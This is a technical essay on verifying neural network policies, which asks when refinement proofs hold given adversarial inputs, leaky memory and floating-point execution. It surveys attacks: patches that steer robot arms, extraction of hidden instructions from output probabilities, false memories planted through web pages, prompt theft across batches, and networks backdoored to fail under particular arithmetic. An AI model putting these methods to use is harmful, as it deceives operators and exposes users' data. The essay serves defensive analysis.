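*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports physical tests in which a robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without an adversarial patch and 12% with it. On a second task, success fell from 58% to 8%. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports smaller drops for two models on another robot. One model's success rate at grabbing a roller fell from 55% to 23%, and the other's fell from 76% to 36%. The attack still reduced success when only one of the robot's cameras could see the object.

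A patch might cause failures just by being unfamiliar, so *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes an ordinary patch as a control. On a set of simulated tasks, the model OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with the ordinary one. Patches optimised without access to the model's internals raised the failure rate to 86.0% in the simulated-patch setting and 79.3% in the physical-patch setting. When patches were optimised with that access, the attack succeeded every time.

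A robot that freezes in front of a patch fails its task but still satisfies a safety rule that always permits waiting. More worryingly, *Hidden in Plain Sight* shows that an attacker could choose the robot's action. In a test on a real robot arm, the patch drove the arm to a target position and held it there. The arm resumed its task when the experimenters removed the patch and returned to the target when they put it back. If an attacker can select a forbidden action in this way, the network does not refine the rule that forbids it.

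Some of these attacks need information about the model that a real attacker may lack. That affects the practical risk but not whether the refinement holds, because a bad input exists however it was found.

### Restricting the inputs

A specification does not have to cover every input, because a precondition can limit the guarantee to inputs that satisfy some condition. In the language of Chen and colleagues, the operation "act" could begin with an assertion such as "assert o = 0 or o = 1". On any other reading the specification aborts, and any behaviour refines an abort, so the network has to match the specification only on readings of 0 and 1. The assertion leaks nothing, because Chen and colleagues define it as a kind of hidden assignment.

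*Automated Verification of Reactive and Concurrent Programs by Calculation* (2020) gives the general rule for refining such a contract. The implementation may accept more inputs than the specification and may allow fewer results on the inputs that the specification accepts.

The proof for the stopping robot already depended on this precondition. The version with an exact cut at 0.5 and the version built from ReLU units behave identically on readings of 0 and 1. But if the memory is 0 and the reading is 0.49, the exact-cut version goes and the ReLU version stops.

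Preconditions can also depend on history. In the chess experiments, the precondition is that every move so far has been legal. *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems* (2015) allows conditions on an infinite sequence of inputs, such as requiring a signal to be true infinitely often.

Designers must also decide what happens after a violation. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) distinguishes specifications that make an input illegal from specifications that accept the input but do not restrict the output. An assertion makes the input illegal. If the assertion fails, the program aborts and guarantees nothing for the rest of the run.

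Suppose the robot's sensor fails once and sends NaN, the "not a number" value used for undefined results. The network updates its memory h to o + ReLU(0.9h − o). If every operation on NaN gives NaN, the memory becomes NaN and stays that way. The test "h > 0" is then false at every later step, so the robot drives through all later warnings. This robot still refines the specification that includes the assertion.

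The designers could instead let the robot stop or go at an invalid reading, set k to 0, and continue as normal. The guarantee would then resume at the next valid reading, and the check would reject the network. This specification is better but harder to satisfy, because the policy's memory has to recover from every invalid input.

### Who has to prove the precondition

If the guarantee has a precondition, whoever analyses the surrounding program must prove that the program supplies only inputs that satisfy it. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2017) gives formulas for computing which inputs are legal for a component, much as a compiler works out which types of data a function accepts.

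A run that aborts on an invalid reading does not count as ending safely, so any chance of an invalid reading weakens the guarantee. Suppose the robot ends safely with probability at least 0.98 in runs where every reading is valid, but 5% of runs contain an invalid reading. The overall probability that the analyst can guarantee is then only 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. The 5% figure would probably come from testing, so it depends on the distribution of test inputs, which an attacker does not have to follow.

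For a sensor that sends 0 or 1, a line of code can enforce the precondition by rejecting everything else. The precondition is much harder to enforce for a camera, because the image must show the scene as it is, and no program can check that from the image alone. Verification tools use simpler conditions, such as the bound on sensor noise in the laser-sensor example of Marzari and colleagues. A printed patch changes a few pixels by more than such a bound allows, so the guarantee does not apply.

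Engineers can choose whether to count the perception system as part of the policy. If they do, o is the raw image, and the network must satisfy the specification on every permitted image. If they don't, o might be just "person" or "clear", which makes the policy much easier to verify, but the perception system then belongs to the surrounding program, and someone has to account for its errors there. The patch works equally well in both cases.

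Legal inputs can still cause failures, as the chess models show. To exclude the games in which those models fail, the precondition would have to be something like "the opponent plays as people usually do". That condition is hard to define, and an opponent has no reason to meet it.

### Rules about actions and claims about the world

"Stop for three steps after a warning" is a rule about observations and actions, so checking it, like checking the door rule, doesn't require a model of the environment. "Never hit a person" is a claim about the world. It can't be the specification of the policy's datatype because the person's position belongs to the surrounding program. Proving it therefore requires a model of the particular environment.

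The analyst has to add facts about the sensor and about people to get from the rule to the claim. Suppose the sensor detects 90% of the people who step into the aisle, and a detected person is clear again within three steps with probability 0.98. The rule then protects a person with probability at least 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. If someone covers the sensor, the rule no longer protects anyone, but the network still refines the specification.

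| Claim | What someone has to prove | Premise that carries the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops after every warning, whatever the readings | The network refines the rule on every sequence of inputs | The network's behaviour on all inputs |
| The robot stops after every warning if the readings are valid | The network refines the rule on valid sequences, and the surroundings supply only valid ones | The precondition |
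| The robot does not hit people | Either of the above, and that obeying the rule keeps people safe in this environment | The model of the sensor and the environment |

A policy can fail even when the model of its environment is accurate. The rules of Go describe the environment exactly, and KataGo still loses to attackers who obey them. When an adversarial patch makes a robot miss a person, the policy may be following its rule, and the fault may instead be a false assumption about the camera.

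To support a claim about one environment, an analyst could verify the network and that environment together instead of proving refinement in every surrounding program. This excludes inputs that the environment never produces, but the result would hold only for that environment, so a new sensor or building would require a new proof. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy, to the policy and its environment, or to a set of possible environments.

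## Whether the policy's memory stays hidden

Covering every input does not help if an attacker can read or change the policy's memory. Chen and colleagues assume that private state is encapsulated and that it leaks only through instructions written into the program. A deployed network can violate either assumption without violating the other.

### Computing the memory from the inputs

Anyone who has the weights of a deterministic policy and sees its inputs can compute its memory by running a second copy, even if that memory is encapsulated. If the stopping robot receives the readings 1, 0, 0, both the robot and the copy end with h = 0.81.

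The guarantee is the same whether the network's weights are secret or published, because the conditions of the proof hold in both cases. The resolver, like the observer in *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* by McIver, Morgan and Rabehaja (2019), already knows the source code, which for a network includes the weights. Data refinement also covers every surrounding program, including those that print each reading.

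Reading the memory directly is a stronger attack, equivalent to adding "print h" to the policy's operation. Whether the refinement still holds depends on what the specification reveals. The stopping robot's specification prints the reading o and the counter k. In the operation condition, the resolver on the specification's side has access to both and picks h itself when rep runs, so printing h gives it no new information. The condition therefore still holds, and an attacker who reads every value of h cannot make the robot break its rule. (Like the earlier checks on this robot, this one does not come from Chen and colleagues.) The alternative specification, which chose blindly among 32 rules, reveals nothing, so the same print makes its operation condition fail.

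A leak of the policy's memory is harmless if the specification only permits or forbids actions and the readings need not be private. The leak matters if the safety claim requires secrecy, such as keeping a patient's messages private, or guarantees the probability of an outcome against an opponent. The guard robot, for example, catches nobody if the intruder can read its stored coin flip. Declaring the leak in the specification would make the proof possible, but only because the specification would no longer guarantee catching anyone. A better repair is to flip the coin at the moment of the check, so that there is no stored value to read.

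Randomness inside the policy only partly hides its memory. For example, a robot might flip a coin at each warning to decide whether to stop for three or four steps, and store the result. An observer who knows the weights and the readings assigns each result probability 1/2 until the fourth step, when the robot's action reveals which it was. A language model also samples its words at random, but it adds them to its context, so anyone with the weights and the complete conversation, including the operator's instructions, can recompute its memory. Only random results that never appear in the output stay hidden, such as sampled reasoning that a service does not display.

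Access to the memory helps an attacker find failures. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that observed a target's internal state at every step, in two-player games and against text-generating models. These adversaries could outperform ones without that access, both early in training and in the long run. Unlike tests against attackers who can't see the memory, a refinement proof also covers attackers who can.

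Inputs can also be inferred from memory. The stopping robot's memory retains little about its past: from h = 0.81, one can infer only that the last warning came two steps ago. Transformers retain much more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to a model's internal states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that under certain conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same states. The states therefore determine the text, though computing it efficiently remains difficult. An engineer who logs these states for debugging should protect the log as carefully as the conversations themselves.

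### Running time and message size

Networks leak in the same way as the if-statements and loops of Kuifje⊓ when the amount of computation depends on the data.

Suppose a robot's camera network stops computing early on easy images, which include 90% of images of an empty aisle and 20% of images with a person in the aisle. The two kinds of image are equally common. A thief can time the computation but can't see the images or what the robot does. The thief guesses "empty" after an early exit and "person" otherwise, and is wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the network always took the same time, that probability would be 0.5. The proof goes wrong at the operation condition because the engineer checked a program without the timing, while the real operation also reveals its running time, as if it ended with an extra print statement. The condition holds for the real operation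 only if the specification reveals at least as much.

Language model services have a similar problem because they stream their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the content of each packet but not its size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use these to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering from among 11,716 unrelated questions, using classifiers trained on traffic from 28 commercial models.

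*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) studies speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several words ahead and the main model checks them together. Correct guesses produce larger packets, and the pattern of correct guesses depends on the prompt. The paper describes attempts to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses encrypted traffic that the researchers recorded from open models they ran themselves, including teams of models working together.

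| Study | What the observer inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | whether the conversation was on the target topic | score of at least 97% for 17 of 28 models, 71% for the most resistant |
| Wei and colleagues | which of 50 questions the user asked | 78% to 100% correct with little randomness in the answers, 24% to 99.6% with more; guessing gives 2% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | which of 10 models answered | 97.7% correct |
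| Pouryousef and colleagues | which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 76.7% correct |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | which of 10 kinds of task a team was doing | up to 90.7% correct |

The score in the first row is 100% if the classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others, and a random ranking would get a little under 50%. Real eavesdroppers face a harder problem because the topic would be much rarer. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, an eavesdropper could still find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models, though they warn that this extrapolates from a test in which the topic was far more common. Pouryousef and colleagues' task was also easier than it would be in practice, because their observer had labelled examples of every possible answer.

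Sampling the answers more randomly weakened the attack of Wei and colleagues but did not stop it, and most low-overhead defences have the same limit. For one model, McDonald and Bar Or found that padding packets with random text lowered their attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and that sending five words or word fragments at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Batching lowered the score much more for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed fixes after these measurements, by November 2025. The most effective defence Wei and colleagues tested against their own attack was padding every packet to one fixed size, which cut the attack's accuracy by 98% but made the payload 230 times as large.

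Models that send each word to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, can leak information through a further channel. *MoEcho* (2025) describes attacks that observe traces of the experts' activity in the hardware and infer prompts, responses and images from them. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, found a leak that does not depend on timing. In the design they attacked, each expert picks which words to process from everything in the current batch, so one user's words can affect another user's output. They recovered a victim's whole prompt from a two-layer model, with about 100 queries per word or word fragment. In the proof, the server's private state then includes the whole batch, and "h := f(h, o); a := g(h)" no longer describes the operation.

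For a robot, the most direct fix is constant-time execution, which cryptographers already use to protect keys. The program avoids branches and memory accesses that depend on private data, so its running time doesn't reveal that data. In Kuifje⊓ this means replacing an if-statement with a hidden assignment. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) applies constant-time execution to the nonlinear functions inside a network, on a small ARM processor, and reports cycle counts that do not depend on the input. It also notes that constant-time methods have received comparatively little attention for neural networks.

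*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) considers delaying every early answer until the slowest possible time, and concludes that this hides the exit perfectly but gives up much of the speed that early exits were meant to provide. Closing the timing channel is worthwhile only if someone relies on the secret. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes such a case, in which a malicious provider supplies a manipulated early-exit network and infers sensitive properties of private inputs from latency alone, without access to the inputs or outputs. The stopping robot's specification reveals its readings and counter anyway, so a running time that depends on h is harmless under the rule, provided the answer still arrives in time.

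### Shared caches

Language model servers often save their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. If several customers share this cache, a fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used timing tests to detect caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

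Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go* that delaying the fast answer until it looks like a slow one fails to hide what is in the cache. When the server skips some work on one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier, so an attacker can learn about the cache from those requests. Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. With a single attempt against one server at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) or more. Delaying only the fast answer left it between 0.96 and 0.99.

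Random delays also have to be much longer than the time difference they hide, because the attacker can average out the noise over many requests. On an idle server, reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times that difference.

Sun and Xiao then prove that this is more than an engineering problem. If the provider allows no leakage, customers within the usual rate limits gain nothing from cached text that others sent, because a customer can benefit only through something they observe, such as a faster answer, and anything they observe is also a signal. The provider can still save computation, for example by releasing each answer when a server without sharing would have.

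This result can be read in terms of refinement. The specification is a server without sharing, and the implementation is a server with a shared cache. The surrounding program contains all the customers, and both servers print their response times. The cached server then refines the other only if its response times reveal nothing more, and under the conditions of the theorem, customers then cannot benefit from sharing. A provider can instead declare the leak and tell customers that others may learn which texts they send, or keep a separate cache for each account.

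Separate caches isolate only the customers that the provider can tell apart. Many people reach a model through a relay, a service that forwards their requests under its own account. *KeyPooling* (2026) measures where such relays merge customers who should have been separate, mainly from the number of cached tokens that providers report with each response. That number reveals what was cached even if response times reveal nothing.

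### Returned probabilities

Some policies return the probability of each action as well as the chosen action. Suppose the stopping robot also returned h as a measure of its caution. A caller can infer from "stop" only that a warning came within the last seven steps, but can infer from h = 0.6561 that the last warning came exactly four steps ago.

Such a policy has a different interface from its specification because it reports a number. Data refinement compares datatypes with the same shared variables, so the specification needs a variable for that number before the conditions can be stated. It must also define which numbers are allowed. For secrecy, the report acts like "print h", which is harmless for the specification that prints o and k but not for one that keeps the readings secret.

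With language models, the secret is often the operator's instructions, which precede the user's message. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that the probabilities for the next word contain enough information to recover much of the preceding text. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and Morris improved on this by combining probabilities from several steps of an answer, and also recovered hidden instructions. They conclude that these probabilities are considerably more vulnerable to this kind of attack than people had thought.

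Returning only the chosen word slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Suppose a model has one of two sets of secret instructions, equally likely, and answers "yes" to some question with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. A caller who sees the probability can tell which set the model has after one query, while a caller who sees only the answer guesses correctly 60% of the time after one query and about 98% of the time after 101 independent queries, by going with the majority. *Language Model Inversion* showed the same effect in practice by recovering prompts from sampled text alone. Because data refinement covers callers who ask any number of questions, a limit on queries helps the proof only if it is part of the datatype.

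An operator can avoid the problem by writing instructions that don't need to stay secret. If a rule such as "never reveal a customer's address" works only while users don't know its wording, the policy does not refine the rule even then, because some caller will happen to send a message that defeats it.

### Memory that callers can edit

So far the attacker has only read the memory. Many AI agents keep notes in files or databases, or reread their own earlier output, and other programs may be able to change this text before the agent reads it. Even without notes, a program that calls a chat model often sends the whole conversation with each request, and it can alter the model's earlier replies before sending them back.

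Memory of this kind is shared state, and treating it as private makes the proof unsound. Suppose an engineer moves the stopping robot's h to a file. A caller sends a warning, sets h to 0 and then sends a quiet reading. The robot goes at the second step, when the rule requires it to stop. All three checks still pass, because none of the robot's own operations has changed. The induction breaks at the caller's code, where it needs

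h := 0 ; rep ⊑ rep ; h := 0.

After the warning, k is 3, so h ends as 1 on the left side and 0 on the right. The rule that rep may touch only private state exists to exclude this case.

An attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory without access to it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed text in documents and web pages that led assistants to store false memories about their users, which could influence later conversations. GPT-5.5 stored the planted memories up to 99.8% of the time, and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that letting agents write and retrieve memories freely helps them with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against planted instructions only partly cover these attacks.

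These attacks leave encapsulation intact. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models the memory after session t as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the record of the session and U is whatever procedure updates the memory. The attacker changes only a tool's output, which becomes part of τ_t, and the agent's own update then stores it. The update has the same form as h′ = f(h, o), with the planted text as an ordinary input. The premise about behaviour on every input fails. If the specification allows an agent to pay only accounts named by the user, and a planted memory later causes it to pay a different account, then the agent does not refine the specification, however well its memory is protected.

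If outsiders can edit the memory, an engineer can move h into the shared state and prove a weaker claim. With h in an open file, the robot still stops at every step with a warning, because max(0.9h, 1) is at least 1 for any number h. It stops for the next two steps only if nobody lowers h during that time. Whoever analyses the surrounding program then has to show that nobody lowers h.

Alternatively, the robot can attach a cryptographic tag to the file and stop whenever the tag is wrong. The rule always permits stopping, so a damaged file only delays the robot. The robot still needs a little private memory for the key and a count of its steps. Without the count, a caller could put back an old file with a valid tag. Even then the refinement is not exact, because a caller who guesses a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The key must be hidden as well as encapsulated, so a timing leak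 that was harmless for the original robot could now let an attacker forge a file and make the robot move.

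## Whether the deployed network is the function that was verified

A simulation proof compares the specification with one program, OP′, so it applies to the robot only if the robot runs OP′. Most tools for verifying networks analyse a function on real numbers, but a computer uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of binary digits.

The difference is usually harmless for the stopping robot. With a decay of 0.9, the values closest to the cut at 0.5 are about 0.531 and 0.478, and rounding changes only their last digits. But if training had ended at a decay of 0.70710679, rounding would matter. The square of that number is just above 0.5, so in exact arithmetic the robot stops for the required three steps. The common 32-bit format, float32, can't represent the number exactly and stores roughly 0.70710677. The computed square is then about 0.49999997, and the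 robot breaks its rule by moving off a step early, even though a proof over the real numbers would show that it follows the rule.

Floating-point numbers at least give Chen and colleagues' theory the discrete state space it needs, but that space is very large. An engineer could run the stopping robot's sixteen cases on the robot's own processor. A function of one float32 number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can still try one by one. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried every input in this way to determine which properties of common activation functions hold. One of them, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

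Checking every case is infeasible for a memory of 64 such numbers. Manino and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of them and an incorrect one on 3%.

### Why the order of addition matters

A network layer mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the products. For real numbers, the order of the additions makes no difference. Float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even numbers, and 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Therefore

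(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

In shorter formats, the order of addition can change the result even for ordinary numbers. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of 1/128, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

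Software orders its additions for speed, and the order depends on the processor, the library and the number of inputs processed at once. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that reverse-engineer this order, which suggests that it is rarely documented. A formula such as h′ = f(h, o) therefore describes many programs whose results differ in the last digits.

### Certificates that fail on the machine

For an image classifier, a robustness certificate guarantees that no image within a stated distance of a given one receives a different label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for certificates that rounding errors made false. They dimmed each test image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the certified region for an image that the network would label differently because of rounding. They tried 64 images on each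 of five implementations from the PyTorch library and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On one fast implementation for graphics processors (GPUs) they succeeded with half the images, and on another with an eighth.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a more careful tool, a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. On three normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only for tiny distances, at most about two millionths, and never for ordinary test images at the usual distances. Murray then altered the networks. In the one that reads handwritten digits, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the original values lose useful precision to rounding. The altered network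 still read 98.33% of test digits correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, and the corresponding counts for the other two networks were 204 and 370.

An attacker can also design a network to misbehave depending on how the machine does its arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like the ones above inside a network, so that a different result would switch on wrong behaviour. One network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten. All ten verifier set-ups they ran on these networks missed the trigger based on precision and the hardest of the triggers based on order.

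The last two attacks require control of the weights, so they matter most to someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source. In normally trained networks, rounding changes the label only for inputs very close to a decision boundary. That is reassuring for an image classifier but less so for refinement, which fails if there is even one bad input sequence. A recurrent policy also feeds its rounding errors back into its memory.

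Some verifiers do account for rounding. Murray built one that calculates how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones and certifies an image only if the margin also covers that difference. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates described above. It certified only slightly fewer images on five of six networks, but on the sixth the share of certified images fell by 27.2 percentage points, and in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. It covers plain feed-forward networks under standard rounding rules, but not the fused operations of specialised hardware. Many widely used verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, still assume real arithmetic.

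The alternative is to make the arithmetic exact. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard point out that if every correct sum is a multiple of some step and the rounding error stays below half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct sum. For a small safety controller, this seems the cleanest solution.

### What a proof-producing verifier checks

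Verifiers are large programs with bugs, so some of them also output a proof that a small independent program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone can check a violation by running the network on the input that causes it. Proving that no violation exists takes more work. A ReLU unit is linear once we know whether its input is positive, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting proof as a tree with a branch for each case. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the remaining linear constraints into a contradiction.

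When the stopping robot has h at least 0.9 and a quiet reading, a tool has to show that the next value, x = 0.9h, is not below the cut at 0.5. A violation would need h ≥ 0.9 and x < 0.5. Multiplying the first constraint by 0.9 gives x ≥ 0.81, so a violation would require 0.81 < 0.5. The multipliers are the proof, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition. When the proof establishes a bound instead of a contradiction, the checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests that no multiplier is negative, that the weighted constraints add up to the right expression, and that the weighted limits stay within the bound. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does the arithmetic in exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver that found the multipliers.

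These proofs can be enormous because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues propose a proof in two parts. The first shows that a smaller, simplified network has the property, and the second shows that the simplified network's outputs include every output the original can produce.

Even a correct proof of this kind is about a function on real numbers. The checker does not test whether the machine computes that function, whether the deployed weights match those in the proof, or whether the property is the right one. A formally verified tool issued the false certificates for Murray's altered networks, so checking the same statement more carefully would not have helped. One could extend the scheme of Elboher and colleagues with a third part, showing that the real-number network plus an allowance for rounding covers every output of the floating-point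 network.

### Results that depend on other users

A policy that runs on a shared server can give different results from one run to the next. The server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes how the results are rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies variation in batch size as the main reason language models answer the same prompt differently even when they always pick the most likely next token. The batch size varies with the load on the server, as the post explains in a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

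Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Chugh recounts in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size, among 4, 8 and 16, and compared the answers of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

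| Number format | Prompts whose first token changed | Prompts with different tokens by token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | none | none |

Batching sometimes changes how a model applies a safety rule. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reviewed 63 cases in which batching seemed to alter whether a small model refused a request or how it answered. Only 17 were genuine changes in behaviour, about 0.16% of the full test set. In a rerun of 55 candidate cases, the label changed in 22 with the standard software and in none with batch-invariant kernels. That rate may be tolerable for a chatbot, but it must be zero for the deployed network to refine a rule that forbids an answer.

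Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) note in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* that a batch of a given shape always produces the same result, so the variation comes from the server switching among a small set of arithmetic paths, not from random noise. This makes the problem easy to miss. For one small model, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size they tried, while texts of 384 tokens gave different scores at more than half of the steps when the batch size was 8 or 16.

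In refinement terms, the server runs OP′₁ ⊓ OP′₂ ⊓ … ⊓ OP′ₙ, with one program for each path. The choice should belong to the resolver, because the load has no known probabilities and an attacker can change it by sending requests. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their definitions determine what to check. A forward translation preserves meets, so the operation condition holds for the whole choice exactly when it holds for each path with the same rep. For the stopping robot, the engineer would have to check all sixteen cases once per path. For a large model, the engineer may not have a list of the paths. If the answer varies with the load, the caller can also learn how busy the server is, which matters if the specification requires that to stay secret.

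In some models, other requests can do more than change the rounding. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, studied models in which each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch. In a toy setting, other users' tokens filled an expert to its limit and changed the model's answer to a simple sum. Without the limit, the attack failed. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes models deliberately built to let one user read or steer another's answer. In both cases, as in the prompt theft by Yona and colleagues, an operation in the model depends on the whole batch.

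Batch-invariant kernels reduce the set of paths to one, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports a substantial performance penalty and suggests that this is why operators use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) gets the same effect with less slowdown by padding every batch to one fixed size, which lets most of the faster routines stay in use. Float32 also helps, at about twice the memory and computation, but it does not remove all variation. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the type and number of GPUs, and still found small differences in accuracy on some tasks in float32. Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several kinds of GPU. A robot that handles one reading at a time on its own processor, with fixed software, avoids most of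 these problems.

### Actions that softmax never rules out

Many policies choose their actions at random. The network gives each action i a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax gives every action a positive probability because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. If the stopping robot scored "stop" at 20 and "go" at 0, it would go with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Under the rule, this probability is exactly 0 while k is above 0, so the refinement is false. More training can reduce the probability but can't make it exactly 0.

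On a real machine, the answer again depends on the code, including the sampler. The usual implementation subtracts the highest score first, and in float32 the exponential then rounds to 0 once the gap exceeds about 104, which makes "go" impossible. For smaller gaps, suppose the sampler draws u uniformly from the multiples of 2⁻²⁴ in [0, 1) and picks the first action at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds u. If "stop" comes first in the list, its probability of nearly 1 rounds to 1 and the robot always stops. If "go" comes first, the robot goes whenever u is 0, which has probability 6 × 10⁻⁸, about thirty times the network's probability for "go" in exact arithmetic.

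Designers can mask the forbidden action by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its probability exactly 0. To apply the mask only when the action is forbidden, the controller must keep the counter k alongside the network. Language model services often sample only from the most likely tokens, which also sets the other probabilities to 0, but a forbidden token can still be sampled if it is among the most likely.

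Another option is greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest score. Proving the rule then means proving that a forbidden action never scores highest. Greedy choice can't satisfy a specification that requires randomness, such as the guard robot's. When two scores nearly tie, rounding determines which action is taken.

The third option is to change the specification to allow the forbidden action with probability at most ε at each step. While k is above 0, the resolver would choose between "stop" and a biased coin that gives "go" with probability ε. A two-action softmax policy stays within this limit if the score for "stop" always exceeds the score for "go" by at least ln(1/ε − 1), which is about 13.8 when ε is one in a million. These probabilities add up over many steps, so ε has to be much smaller than the total risk the designers would accept.

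### Changes after the proof

Any change to the weights or number format replaces OP′, so the old proof no longer applies. The most common such change is quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. If an engineer rounds the stopping robot's decay to the nearest sixteenth, a decay of 0.71 becomes 0.6875, whose square is 0.473, and the robot moves off a step early. A decay of 0.9 becomes 0.875, and the robot stops for six steps instead of seven. This second robot still refines the rule, but its translation needs a new table because the old one lists memory values that no longer occur.

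Larger models can fail completely. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in float16, the internal values exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and every output score became NaN. Less obvious failures are more dangerous. Kadadekar cites earlier findings that compression can change a model's safety behaviour in ways that ordinary performance tests do not detect.

It is therefore best to quantise the network before verifying it. If a proof already exists for the original network, differential verification may extend it to the quantised one by bounding how far their outputs can differ. The methods Murray surveys assume that both networks run in real arithmetic, so they do not account for rounding errors.

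Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further on new data, can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models to widen the gap between the two most likely tokens, so that batching would alter fewer answers. The share of altered answers fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A proof about the original network's answers would not cover the fine-tuned network.

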